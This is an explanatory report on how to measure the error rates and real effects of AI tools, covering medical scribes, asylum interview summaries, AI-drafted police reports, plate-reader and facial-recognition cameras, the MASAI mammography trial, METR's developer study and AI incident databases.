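The source can also be wrong. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* describes staged medical visits in which an interpreter made 20 known mistakes. One AI scribe repeated 11 of them in the note, and another repeated 12. A grader who understood only the interpreter's words would have marked those passages as correct.

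The last of the five steps matters because the same errors can look rare or common. In an invented example, graders check 200 notes, each of which has 50 sentences and should contain 30 facts.

| | Inventions | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Errors found | 24 | 36 |
| Checked against | 10,000 sentences | 6,000 required facts |
| Rate per sentence or fact | 0.24% | 0.6% |
| Notes with at least one | 22 | 32 |
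| Share of notes | 11% | 16% |

A vendor could truthfully say that more than 99.7% of sentences contain no invented content, even though one note in nine contains some. The rate per note is more useful to a doctor, who has to sign whole notes. At 20 notes a day, about two would contain invented content.

Real evaluations also report rates per item. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* tested a scribe on simulated medication histories and found errors in 46 of 2,160 data points, or 2%. If each history had 20 data points and the errors fell at random, about a third of the histories would contain at least one error.

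### AI medical scribes

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-month pilot at the University of California, Davis, in 2024. Thirty-one doctors used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes and graded 356 of the drafts. They rated the possible harm of each error from 0 to 5, and ratings of 4 and 5 appear as serious in the table.

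| Type of error | Drafts affected | Drafts with a serious one |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 64 (18%) | 7 (2%) |
| Invention | 41 (11.5%) | 9 (2.5%) |
| Real remark included wrongly or attributed to the wrong person | 33 (9.3%) | 5 (1.4%) |
| Bias | 4 (1.1%) | 2 (0.6%) |

One of the serious errors was a false statement that the patient had diabetes. Omissions were more common than inventions, but 22% of inventions were serious, compared with 11% of omissions, a difference that a single combined count would have hidden.

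About a third of the drafts had some error, and 19 (5.3%) had a serious one. Taylor and colleagues emphasise that the other 94.7% were free of significant errors. At a rate of 5.3%, about 400 of the 7,545 drafts would have had a serious error.

Entering a grade typically took only 38 seconds, but the method had weaknesses. The doctors had volunteered for the pilot, and most graded fewer notes than the researchers had asked for. Each doctor graded their own notes from memory, typically about four hours after the visit. A doctor who has forgotten a patient's remark is unlikely to notice that it is missing from the note, so the count of omissions may well be too low.

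In a Veterans Health Administration study, 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians wrote notes from the same recordings of five staged visits (UW Medicine, 2026). Six independent raters scored each note without knowing who or what had written it, according to NEJM Clinician. *AI ambient dictation falls short of human notes in primary care* (epocrates, 2026) reports that the AI notes scored lower on all five visits, by as much as 23 points on a 50-point scale. The AI scribes did especially badly when there was background noise or people wore masks, according to The Hospitalist.

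This is good evidence that the human notes were better on those visits. But five visits is a very small sample, and a quality score isn't an error rate. The clinicians may also have taken more care with a recording than they would at the end of a busy clinic.

That might explain why a smaller trial got the opposite result. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* compared 18 AI notes with notes that clinicians had written in their normal practice. The AI notes scored higher overall, at 37.1 out of 40 against 34.6, mainly because they were more thorough and better organised. The clinicians' notes scored slightly higher on accuracy, at 4.83 out of 5 against 4.67. With 18 pairs, that gap could easily be due to chance, but a buyer should still ask for the accuracy score separately.

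Ars Technica's *Your doctor’s AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds* (2026) reports that Ontario's auditor general found accuracy problems with all 20 scribes the provincial government had approved for doctors to buy. Testers had run two simulated consultations through each scribe. If a third of notes contained an error, as at Davis, only about 11 of the 20 scribes should have made an error in at least one of their two notes. So the Ontario conversations were probably harder, the graders stricter or the scribes worse.

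Note accuracy counted for only 4% of a vendor's score in the selection of AI scribes, while a presence in Ontario counted for up to 30%, according to Tech Newsday's *AI healthcare tools fabricate and miss critical patient information, Ontario auditors find*. A vendor could therefore win approval even if its scribe wrote very poor notes.

Will Falk, a consultant who has written about AI in Canadian healthcare, objected in Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026) that the audit covered scribes from 2024, not current use. The objection is fair and also applies to the Davis pilot. Falk added that scribes probably still invent things and that every serious deployment assumes a clinician will review the notes. But according to CP24 (2026), the auditor found that Ontario didn't require users to confirm they had checked the notes.

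Hospitals usually justify buying AI scribes by citing time savings and satisfaction. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, a medical group reports that its clinicians considered the scribe safe as long as they checked each note, and that patients were as satisfied as before. Neither result measures the error rate, and patients may never see the mistakes in their notes.

AI scribes appear to save little time. The ACLU quotes a summary of a 2026 study by Rotenstein and colleagues, in which scribes saved about 13 minutes per eight hours of scheduled appointments and didn't reduce work after hours. For a doctor who sees 20 patients in that time, this is 39 seconds per patient. An extra minute spent checking each note would erase the saving.

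### Pieces Technologies and the rate of one in 100,000

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software summarises hospital patients' records, advertised a far lower error rate. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*, it claimed a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below one per 100,000, which is the same number.

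In September 2024 the Texas Attorney General announced a settlement with Pieces, whose software at least four large Texas hospitals were using. In the press release, his office called the company's figures "likely inaccurate" and said they may have deceived hospitals.

Pieces didn't explain what the 100,000 were. It had produced 5.4 million summaries. One severe error per 100,000 summaries would make 54 in total, but one per 100,000 sentences would make 1,080 if each summary had 20 sentences. The choice of unit also changes the Davis rate. Nine of the 356 drafts had a serious invention, which, counted per draft, is about 2,500 times the rate Pieces advertised. If those drafts averaged 300 words, the same nine inventions would come to about eight per 100,000 words. The two tools do different jobs and their evaluators defined severity differently, so these rates don't show which tool is better.

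A rate this low is also very hard to verify. By the rule of three, graders would have to check about 300,000 summaries without finding a severe error to support a claim of less than one per 100,000 summaries. If two graders each spent five minutes on every summary, the work would take 50,000 hours in total. If the claim were less than one per 100,000 sentences instead, they would have to check about 15,000 summaries, which is still far more than anyone graded in the scribe studies above.

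The settlement carried no financial penalty. For five years, Pieces must explain what any advertised accuracy figure means and how the company calculated it, according to The HIPAA Journal's *Texas Attorney General Resolves Investigation of GenAI Healthcare Technology Firm*. The law firm Kelley Drye's commentary *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* adds that the company can instead have an outside auditor substantiate the figure.

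Pieces denied any wrongdoing and said its rate was accurate. It told The HIPAA Journal that the attorney general's press release misrepresented the settlement, which didn't mention the safety of its products, and that the industry had no standard way to classify invented details in hospital summaries. The press release gave no error rate of its own, so outsiders can't tell whether the company's figure was wrong. Without a standard, it is more important for a vendor to publish its definition, as the settlement requires.

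### Summaries of asylum interviews

Britain's Home Office tested a tool that summarises transcripts of interviews with asylum seekers, which can run to 50 pages or more. Technical specialists checked every summary before the officials who decide claims could use it. They removed 9% of the summaries as inaccurate or incomplete, according to the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025).

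The evaluation was right to check drafts before anyone used them, which is important. But it doesn't say how many summaries there were, how many errors were inventions or omissions, or how severe the errors were. Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) points out that the public also doesn't know how the errors were distributed by nationality, language or case complexity. A tool that failed on 3% of simple cases and 30% of complicated ones could have the same average error rate.

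Officials with the summaries took 23 minutes (32%) less to review transcripts than a comparison group. Officials logged their own times, for 334 cases with the tool and 95 without. In a sample of decisions, quality was similar in the two groups.

These results cover only the 91% of summaries that passed the specialists' check, so they don't show what would happen if officials also received the faulty ones. The 23-minute saving also excludes the specialists' time. Averaged over all the summaries, including those the specialists removed, the saving is about 21 minutes each. If specialists took longer than that on average to compare a summary with a 50-page transcript, the Home Office lost time overall.

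In a survey with 26 responses, 77% of users said the tool helped them understand a case quickly, while 23%, or about six people, were not fully confident in its summaries. The summaries didn't cite places in the transcript, which made them harder to check.

The tool went into operation on 27 April 2026. A member of Parliament had asked how the Home Office would keep faulty summaries from reaching officials. In *Asylum*, the minister, Norris (2026), replied that officials must read all the evidence before deciding, that the department regularly checks interviews and decisions, and that it was still setting out how to evaluate the tool and collect feedback. The reply didn't mention specialists checking each summary. Officials who read the whole transcript have a good chance of noticing an error, but it is then less clear how they save a third of their time.

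Asylum seekers might spot errors that officials miss, because they know what they said. But according to a legal opinion reported by the immigration law site EIN, applicants don't see the summary and apparently aren't told about the AI.

### AI-drafted police reports

Axon's Draft One turns audio from an officer's body camera into a draft report. Axon's publicity quoted an officer who said colleagues testing it spent 82% less time writing reports. In Fort Collins, Colorado, reports took eight minutes with the tool and 23 without, according to KQED. Officers may have chosen the tool for simpler incidents, so this comparison can't isolate its effect.

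*No Man's Hand* (Adams, Barter and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial in Manchester, New Hampshire, in which 42 officers were assigned to use Draft One and 43 to write as usual. Across 755 reports, the time from opening to submission did not differ significantly between the two groups.

The precision of that result depends on the analysis. In the main one, reports with the tool took 30 minutes less on average, but a few reports took extremely long, so the 95% range ran from about 107 minutes saved to 48 lost. That range is too wide to rule out a large benefit. An analysis on a logarithmic scale, which gives those few reports less weight, put the saving at 2%, with a range from 20% saved to 20% lost. So the tool clearly didn't cut the time for a typical report by 82%. It may still have sped up the narrative, which is only part of a report. Officers also have to enter details of every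 person and piece of property. Boehme, Adams and colleagues (2025) found in *Writing at the speed of hype* that nearly half of the officers who used the tool nonetheless believed it saved them time.

Police in Anchorage, Alaska, dropped Draft One after a three-month trial. The digital rights group EFF reports that the time officers spent reviewing drafts had reduced the time the tool saved.

There is much less evidence on errors. Adams and other researchers later gave 80 reports from the Manchester trial to 92 experienced police supervisors without telling them which ones involved AI. The supervisors rated the AI-assisted reports lower on accuracy, with a p-value of 0.038. But accuracy was one of six aspects they rated, and if the six comparisons were independent, at least one would have a p-value that low by chance about one time in five. The ratings also measure how accurate the reports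 seemed, not whether they matched the camera footage.

*An Evaluation of the Pilot Application of Artificial Intelligence* (Walley and Glasspoole-Bird, 2025) examined ADA, a tool that British police in Hertfordshire used to draft witness statements from video interviews with victims of domestic abuse. In one draft, ADA added that the weather was clear and that nothing blocked the witness's view, though neither detail was in the interview. A court could give weight to such details. *Responsible AI in criminal justice* (2026) warns that an addition or omission could strengthen a weak case or weaken a strong one.

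The examples came from the developers' error log, so they can't be used to calculate an error rate. Walley and Glasspoole-Bird report that invented details became easier to prevent as the pilot went on, while users said omissions were common. ADA added an estimated 18.5 minutes of work per incident. According to *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026), the force has since stopped using an AI transcription tool that also drafted reports. That tool was apparently ADA.

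Walley and Glasspoole-Bird also compared AI statements with officers' statements from the same interviews. In one AI statement, the suspect took the phone from the victim's hand and disconnected her emergency call, while the officer wrote that the suspect knocked it out of her hand. The evaluators noticed the difference but didn't say which version the interview supported. People make mistakes in statements too, so finding out which one is wrong requires checking the recording.

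An auditor checking a Draft One report may have the recording but not the AI's draft. EFF found that officers copy the text into their report and that the draft disappears when they close the window. Without the draft, supervisors can't measure the tool's error rate or tell how much an officer changed, and an officer may be unable to tell a judge which sentences the AI wrote. *From Weapons to Events* (2026), a paper on AI analysis of police video, argues that people contesting an AI-generated claim need to know that AI generated it and to have the footage it refers to, the model version, the output log and the tool's error rates in similar conditions.

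### How often reviewers catch the errors

The person who checks an AI-written record may have little to check it against, though vendors and public agencies often cite this check in response to concerns about errors. In Hertfordshire, catching invented details depended partly on the interviewer's memory. At Davis, doctors left 15% of the 960 drafts with editing data unchanged, though some of those may have needed no edits.

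*From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) describes a study in 16 Kenyan clinics that measured how clinicians handled natural errors, meaning errors the tool had made by itself. Reviewers found harmful AI recommendations in 115 of 1,469 patient visits, and 67 of these recommendations ended up in the final records, so clinicians kept out only 42%. Clinicians may have read some of the 67 carefully and agreed with them.

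These were errors in medical advice, which may be harder or easier to catch than a false sentence in a note. They didn't necessarily harm patients. A later trial of 9,691 patients found no significant difference in how often treatment failed within 14 days.

Supervisors may not provide much of a second check. In the blind experiment on police reports, they rated AI-assisted reports as less complete than those written without AI, but approved about 22% of each.

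An organisation can test its reviewers by planting errors in drafts and counting how many they remove. Axon's Draft One has an option to insert silly sentences for this purpose, but the company's chief executive has said that most agencies leave it off, according to Techdirt's *ACLU Points Out More Problems With AI-Generated Police Reports*. A silly sentence tests only whether the officer read the draft. Testing whether reviewers would catch a realistic mistake requires a plausible error, such as a wrong dose or a threat attributed to the wrong speaker. The software must also prevent the record from becoming final until somebody has removed the planted error.

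The catch rate makes a large difference to the final records. If doctors at Davis caught 75% of the serious errors, about 100 of the estimated 400 faulty drafts would still have contained a serious error after review. If they caught only 42%, as in Kenya, more than 230 would have.

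## Comparing outcomes with and without the tool

An organisation can't decide whether to use a tool from its error rate alone, because whatever the tool replaces makes errors too. An AI scribe that puts serious errors in 5% of notes is an improvement on doctors who would make such errors in 8% of their own notes, but not on doctors who would make them in 2%. High precision isn't enough either, because people might have found the same cases without the tool.

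Measuring a tool's effect requires estimating what would have happened without it. Researchers do this with a comparison group of similar people or places that didn't have the tool over the same period. Police forces and vendors more often compare a place's figures from before and after it adopted the tool. This is easy because the figures already exist, but it counts the effects of everything else that changed in the meantime as effects of the tool.

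### Croydon with cameras, Denver without them

From October 2025 to March 2026, the Metropolitan Police ran facial recognition from cameras on lampposts and other street furniture in Croydon, south London. The force's announcement, *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot*, reports that crime in the area was 10.5% lower than in the same months a year earlier, and that offences of violence against women and girls were down 21%. The announcement comes close to saying that the cameras caused the fall but does not say so. IET's *One arrest every 35 minutes during six-month facial recognition trial in London* reported that the technology "led to" it.

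The cameras clearly helped officers find wanted people. Police made 173 arrests, and 61% of the offences behind them took place in Croydon, so the arrests could plausibly have reduced crime there. The 10.5% fall in crime is much weaker evidence, because the force gave no figure for any similar town centre. If crime on other south London high streets fell by 8% over the same months, the cameras could account for only two or three percentage points of Croydon's fall. If crime rose elsewhere, the cameras may have reduced it in Croydon by more than the force suggests.

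The cameras were also off most of the time. At one arrest every 35 minutes, the 173 arrests took about 100 of the nearly 4,400 hours in six months. For the cameras to cut overall crime by a tenth, the arrests would need lasting effects, or offenders would have to stay away during the 98% of the time when the cameras were off. That is possible, since a passer-by may not know whether a camera on a lamppost is running.

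The Croydon pilot can't separate the effect of the software from that of the officers, who were on the street whenever the cameras were on and could have deterred crime without them. Research on ordinary security cameras suggests that accompanying measures matter. Piza (2026), in *Expansion of Police Surveillance Technology*, reports that cameras reduce crime by about 13% on average, and by about 34% where police or councils combine them with measures such as directed patrols or better street lighting.

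Another difficulty is that the force chose Croydon partly because it was a crime hotspot. Places chosen after a bad spell tend to improve whatever anyone does, an effect called regression to the mean. Suppose 100 neighbourhoods each average 100 offences every six months and differ only by chance. The worst ten in any half-year will have about 117 offences each. In the next half-year they will average 100 again, a fall of 15% with no intervention. This matters less in Croydon if its crime had been high for many years, but the force's plans will make the problem worse. It is extending the cameras to the West End, and the Metropolitan Police's *Met Commissioner to announce plans to introduce LFR into crime hotspots* explains that officers can move them as new hotspots emerge. If cameras always go where crime has just risen, they will nearly always appear to reduce it. The force could avoid this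 by listing twice as many suitable sites as it has cameras for and choosing among them at random.

Critics of plate readers made the same kind of claim in reverse. Denver's contract with Flock ended in March 2026, and the replacement cameras weren't yet working. Police recorded 312 stolen cars that April, down 29% from 439 in April 2025, when the Flock cameras were on. Auto Buzz Today's *Denver Shuts Down Flock Cameras, Auto Theft Declines* (2026), which relays reporting by the television station 9News, took this as a sign that the cameras had made little difference. But the article also reports that car theft fell 39% across Colorado that month, or by 521 cars, which works out to a fall of about 44% outside Denver.

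The city had earlier credited the cameras with a fall in car theft while they were running. In Denver7's *Denver City Council rejects contract expansion for license plate recognition cameras*, the mayor's office says that car theft dropped by 40% in 2024 and that plate readers were "a key driver". A police commander's figures in the Denver Gazette imply a fall closer to 29%, from more than 12,000 thefts in 2023 to 8,550 in 2024. The cameras arrived only in May 2024, and thefts were also falling well beyond Denver. CBS News Colorado's *Car thefts in Colorado decrease for second year in a row* gives totals for the whole metropolitan area, which allow a comparison between the city and its suburbs.

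| | Cars stolen before | Cars stolen after | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denver, 2023 to 2024 (cameras installed) | over 12,000 | 8,550 | at least 29% |
| Denver's suburbs, same years | under 11,600 | about 8,600 | at most 26% |
| Denver, April 2025 to April 2026 (cameras off) | 439 | 312 | 29% |
| Rest of Colorado, same months | about 900 | about 500 | about 44% |

Both episodes slightly favour the cameras when Denver is compared with other places. Denver did a little better than its suburbs in the year the cameras arrived, and worse than the rest of the state in the month after they were switched off. The fall in April 2026 is therefore not evidence against the cameras, and most of the fall in 2024 probably had other causes.

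These comparisons are limited, though, because the figures come from different sources and April is a single month. Denver had also taken other steps against car theft. Axios' *Reported car thefts plummet in Denver* (2025) describes a seven-person undercover team and a system, begun in 2023, that lets owners share a stolen car's GPS location with police. A 2023 state law removed the price threshold that had allowed prosecutors to charge thefts of cheaper cars as misdemeanours, but it applied throughout Colorado and so can't explain why Denver differed. The most useful check would compare Denver with the rest of the state in the first three months of 2026. If Denver was already lagging while the cameras were on, the lag wasn't caused by switching them off.

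### Randomised trials of plate readers on patrol cars

In a randomised trial, researchers use chance to assign the tool, so the groups differ at the outset only by luck. Such trials of licence plate readers were run more than a decade ago, when the readers were mounted on patrol cars.

*Combating Vehicle Theft in Arizona* (2012) reports one such comparison, of license plate readers in Mesa. The researchers sent patrols to roads that thieves were likely to use rather than to the places where cars went missing, because owners often take a while to report a theft and the car isn't on the hot list until they do. According to an essay in City Journal, the readers led to more arrests and more recovered cars but no decline in theft. Mesa's police would have had plenty of true success stories, and an audit of their alerts might have looked good too, but neither would have shown that thefts hadn't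 declined.

In a trial, George Mason University researchers sent patrols with license plate readers to places with many car thefts and found no detectable effect on theft either. Piza concludes that well-designed field experiments consistently find no deterrent effect beyond that of an ordinary patrol. CrimeSolutions' *License Plate Recognition Technology*, a US Justice Department assessment, rates the technology ineffective at deterring crime.

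These trials could still have missed a modest effect. If each group in a trial had about 150 thefts, chance alone would often produce a gap of 17, which is as large as an 11% reduction. The trials also tested plate readers on patrol cars, which scan for part of a shift, whereas cities now buy fixed cameras that record the same road all day and store the data for detectives to search.

The evidence on detective work is also thin. Piza cites a large police agency that documented using plate readers in 5% to 7% of the investigations where they might have been relevant. The readers helped solve about 19% of the cases in which they were used, or roughly 1% of all eligible cases. The true share may be higher, since detectives don't record every search. Koper and Lum (2019), in *The Impacts of Large-Scale License Plate Reader Deployment on Criminal Investigations*, followed cases in a city that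 installed nearly 100 fixed readers. Police solved more cases afterwards, but the improvement was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for other factors. In Atlantic City, New Jersey, which put readers on every road in and out, the share of shootings that police solved did not change significantly.

### Fixed cameras in 216 police agencies

The best evidence so far on fixed plate readers is a 2026 working paper by Scott Mourtgos and Ian Adams, two criminologists and former police officers. Flock based its claim to help solve 10% of reported crime on a survey of its own customers. Mourtgos and Adams instead compared Flock's customers with police agencies that didn't have the cameras, using FBI crime figures.

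West (2026) describes the study in detail in *ALPRs and Vehicle Theft*. He is a researcher at the Institute for Justice, which opposes the way cities use these cameras, but he quotes the paper closely. The study covers 216 agencies that switched on their first Flock camera between 2017 and 2023, though only 168 have data from both before and after they did so. West counts 3,108 comparison agencies, while Mourtgos and Adams mention 1,800 in the same population range in their City Journal essay. The typical agency started with six cameras and had 23 after a year.

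The method is a version of what economists call difference-in-differences:

1. For each agency, take the month it switched on its first camera and measure how car theft changed over the following year.
2. Measure the change over the same months at agencies of similar size that had no cameras, or didn't have them yet.
3. Subtract the second change from the first, and average the results over all the adopting agencies.

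Suppose thefts stay at 100 a month in a town with cameras but rise from 100 to 112 in similar towns without them. The method assumes that thefts in the first town would also have risen to 112, so it estimates that the cameras reduced theft by 11%, even though theft there did not fall. Car theft surged across the United States after 2019, so a reduction reported in the study may not mean that thefts fell.

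Mourtgos and Adams estimated these changes over the first year:

| Measure | Estimated change |
|---|---|
| Car thefts | 11% lower |
| Car thefts relative to other property crime | 5.2% lower |
| Share of car thefts that led to an arrest | 15.9% higher |
| Typical time to recover a car, among recovered cars | 0.28 days (about 7 hours) shorter |
| Recovery across all stolen cars | No detectable improvement |

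The method works only if both groups would have followed the same trend without the cameras. Nobody can prove that, but researchers can check whether the trends matched beforehand. Here they didn't, because arrest rates at the adopting agencies began rising three months before the cameras went on. Mourtgos and Adams acknowledge this and offer several explanations: police may have been preparing for the cameras or testing some of them, the recorded dates may be wrong, or the purchase may have been part of a wider campaign against car theft. If there was such a campaign, other parts of it caused some of the improvement. Mourtgos and Adams concede that they can't distinguish between these explanations with their data.

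West found the same problem with the headline figure. According to the paper's supplementary tables, car theft at the adopting agencies was already falling, relative to the others, in each of the four months before activation. Mourtgos and Adams argue in City Journal that the cameras probably mattered because other property crime in the same places didn't fall as much. That is a reasonable argument against a general drop in crime or a change in how police record it, but it doesn't rule out a campaign aimed at car thieves, which also wouldn't affect burglary or shoplifting.

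The 5.2% is the more trustworthy estimate, because the ratio of car theft to other property crime changed in similar ways in both groups before the cameras arrived. It may be too low if the cameras also deter burglars, since a fall in burglary would raise the ratio. If it is about right and other property crime stays the same, a city with 1,000 car thefts a year would have around 50 fewer.

The rise in the arrest rate is less impressive than it sounds. Nationally, police made an arrest in only 8.2% of car thefts in 2023, and raising that by 15.9% gives 9.5%. The rate also rises when thefts fall, even if police make no more arrests. With 11% fewer thefts and 15.9% more arrests per theft, the number of arrests would be only about 3% higher (0.89 × 1.159 = 1.03). This is rough, because the two estimates come from separate calculations, but it suggests that much of the improvement came from the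 drop in thefts. Flock Safety's *Independent Study* (2026) nevertheless states that "arrests for motor vehicle theft rose 15.9%", which is the increase in arrests per theft.

It is less surprising that the cameras didn't improve recoveries overall. They help only if a stolen car passes a working camera, with a readable plate that is already on the hot list, while an officer is free to respond. Owners find many cars themselves, and others turn up crashed or abandoned. Some thieves also exploit the delay before the owner reports the theft. The Colorado Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Phil Weiser, Denver DA John Walsh announce takedown* describes a Colorado gang that stole pickup trucks from airport car parks. The owners didn't know until they flew home days later, so the plate readers had nothing to match until then.

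Flock supplied the records of when each agency's cameras went live and answered questions about its products. It says it didn't pay for the study or influence the results. The outcome data came from the FBI, so Flock could not have skewed them. Errors in Flock's activation dates may be one reason arrests seemed to rise too early. An outside check of those dates against the agencies' own records would help settle which explanation is right.

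Mourtgos and Adams write that the cameras are "associated with" less theft, but Flock says in its summary of the paper that the study identified causal effects. Flock also emphasises that theft fell most where it had been worst, and infers that cameras help most there. That may be true, but regression to the mean would produce the same pattern, especially as the comparison agencies had less car theft to begin with.

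### Mammography with AI support

A tool that works on one person at a time is easier to randomise than a network of street cameras. MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), a trial in Sweden, measured a tool's benefit, false positives and misses together. A silent trial, in which nobody acts on the tool's output, can measure errors but not benefit.

Between April 2021 and December 2022, the MASAI researchers randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to one of two ways of reading their breast scans. In the standard group, two radiologists read each scan. In the other group, a program called Transpara first scored each scan's risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist then read each scan that scored 9 or below, and two read each scan that scored 10. The program also marked suspicious areas on the riskier scans.

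Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues reported the screening results in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2025. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues reported the interval cancers in *The Lancet* in 2026. These are cancers that doctors diagnosed after a clear screening and before the next one was due, and they serve as the trial's count of misses.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
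| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Women called back for tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Screening with AI support found 29% more cancers than standard screening, with almost the same number of false positives and 44% fewer readings. About 30% of the women called back in the AI-supported group had cancer, compared with 26% in the standard group. Without all these results, readers could not rule out that the program found more cancers simply by calling back more women, or that it saved work but missed more cancers.

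The AI-supported group had 12% fewer interval cancers per woman, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the trial doesn't show that the program reduced them. The researchers had set out to show only that AI-supported reading was not more than 20% worse on this measure, and it passed that test.

Sensitivity was 80.5% with the program and 73.8% without it, counting interval cancers as the misses. But the two figures have different denominators, because cancers found at screening plus interval cancers totaled 420 with the program and 355 without it. The women were randomly assigned to groups of about equal size, so both groups should have had about the same number of cancers. A gap of 65 is larger than chance would usually produce. Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably have gone undetected until after the trial's follow-up ended if the program had not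 been used.

Some of the extra cancers would have turned up at the next screening, perhaps at a more dangerous stage, and the purpose of screening is to find these early. Others might never have harmed the patient, so treating them does her no good. Many of the extra invasive cancers were small and hadn't spread to the lymph nodes, which fits either explanation. Later screening rounds should help distinguish the two, because cancers that the tool merely found earlier will be missing from its group's later totals. The trial was not designed to show whether fewer women die when the tool is used.

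MASAI is strong evidence for this program, in this screening service, with these radiologists. The researchers tested one AI product on images from one make of mammography machine, and the radiologists were mostly experienced. Another vendor can't use the result as evidence for its own software, which might miss different cancers. The comparison also differs by country. In the United States, one radiologist usually reads each scan, so there is usually no second reading for the program to save, and a hospital would need to compare the program with a single reader.

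### Programmers who felt faster

Many organisations ask users whether a tool helps instead of using a comparison group. Users can be mistaken. Many officers in the New Hampshire trial of Draft One seem to have misjudged how much time it saved them. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found a larger gap between programmers' beliefs and the measured effect.

Becker, Rush and colleagues describe METR's trial in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). Sixteen experienced programmers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, in software projects they had worked on for an average of about five years. The researchers randomly chose whether the programmers could use AI for each task. When AI was allowed, most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and the Claude models of early 2025.

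Tasks took 19% longer when the programmers could use AI than when they couldn't. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still estimated that it had cut it by 20%.

The size of the slowdown is uncertain, since the 95% range ran from about 2% to 39%. The programmers knew their projects unusually well, which left less for AI to add, so the result is weak evidence about beginners or unfamiliar code. Their mistaken belief that the tool saved time is easier to generalise, because a programmer does each task only once and never finds out how long it would have taken the other way. Writing an instruction and waiting for an answer may also feel easier than writing code, and it is natural to mistake less effort for less time.

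The 19% figure is now out of date. METR began a larger trial with newer tools in August 2025 and reported on it in February 2026 in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. Programmers from the original trial were an estimated 18% faster with AI (range: 38% faster to 9% slower), and new recruits were an estimated 4% faster (range: 15% faster to 9% slower). Both ranges include zero effect, but METR thought the true gain was probably larger than these estimates.

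Some programmers refused to join METR's study because they didn't want to work without AI, even for half of their tasks. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they might have to do them without AI. AI probably helped most with those tasks, so leaving them out made the tools look less useful than they were. METR decided to change the design because it could no longer get a fair comparison group from people who had come to depend on the tools.

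Coding tools have improved much since then. Current AI agents often need little help to finish software tasks that would take a skilled programmer a day or more, so neither of METR's estimates applies to them. Programmers who report large time savings today may well be right, but those in the 2025 trial were just as sure that the tools had saved them time, when in fact the tools had slowed them down.

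## What incident tracking has shown

A trial covers one tool for a limited time, so it can easily miss a rare failure, or one that nobody thought to test for. Incident records collect failures from many tools and places. Some collections rely on press reports, some on legally required reports, and a few on what developers choose to publish. Incident records are useful for learning how tools can fail, but only those for driverless cars support a reasonably good estimate of the failure rate, and only for one company.

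### Databases built from press reports

Sean McGregor began work on the AI Incident Database in late 2018, because companies were repeating one another's mistakes and nobody kept a shared record of them. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) takes aviation as the model, which became very safe partly by studying past accidents. Anyone can submit a news report, and editors decide whether it describes an incident. They group reports about the same event, so the 5,300 reports in the database on 13 October 2025 covered only 1,200 incidents, according to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026).

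The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that also draws on the news, using software to gather articles. It includes hazards, meaning potential dangers, as well as incidents. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* uses a language model to help sort records from the AI Incident Database by cause and type of harm. Because the tracker collects no incidents of its own, agreement between it and the database isn't evidence that either is complete.

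*The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) quotes yearly totals from Stanford University's annual AI Index: 149 incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025.

Systems that generate images, video or voices account for around half of reported incidents, according to the MIT tracker. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation have made up a growing share of incidents since 2022, as has false or misleading information. The share of incidents that people cause on purpose has risen every year since 2021. A hospital or police force can therefore learn little from the yearly total about the tools it might buy, because a wave of deepfake scams could double the total without any change in how well those tools work.

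The tracker also shows that the share of incidents that come from a system's lack of capability or robustness has fallen steadily since 2021. The number of such incidents could still have risen. If they made up 40 of 100 incidents in one year and 80 of 400 a few years later, their share would have halved while their number doubled.

Press coverage also affects which companies appear in incident databases. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, warns that these databases overrepresent large, English-speaking companies. It links OpenAI to more incidents than any company registered with the US securities regulator except Alphabet, Google's parent. OpenAI has a very large user base and gets close press attention, so its high count isn't evidence that its products are more dangerous than a small firm's.

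### What a rising count can mean

The number of recorded incidents is the product of three quantities:

recorded incidents = amount of use × harmful events per use × share of harmful events that somebody records

The incident count rose by a factor of 2.4 from 2023 to 2025. If AI use tripled and the share of incidents that were recorded stayed the same, harm per use fell by about a fifth. If use instead rose by only half, harm per use rose by about 60%. The incident count alone isn't enough to determine which happened.

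The share of AI failures that gets recorded can rise or fall. Journalists are more likely to cover a failure when the public is interested in AI, but they may stop covering failures that have become routine. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes both effects and suggests that growing underreporting probably far outweighs the effect of public interest.

*The Watchtower Imperative* calls the totals severe underestimates, which is very likely right. It also takes the rise in the totals as a sign that safety work is falling behind deployment, but the undercount doesn't support that conclusion. If databases recorded 1% of harmful events every year, the totals would be far too low but the trend would still be correct. The trend becomes unreliable too if that share keeps changing.

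Dates and definitions also make incident totals hard to interpret. Databases usually date an incident by when someone reported it, which can be months after it happened, so some of the harm in the 2025 total may have happened in 2024. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) points out that some definitions include harm that could have happened but didn't, and that nobody has settled whether a recurring failure is one incident or many.

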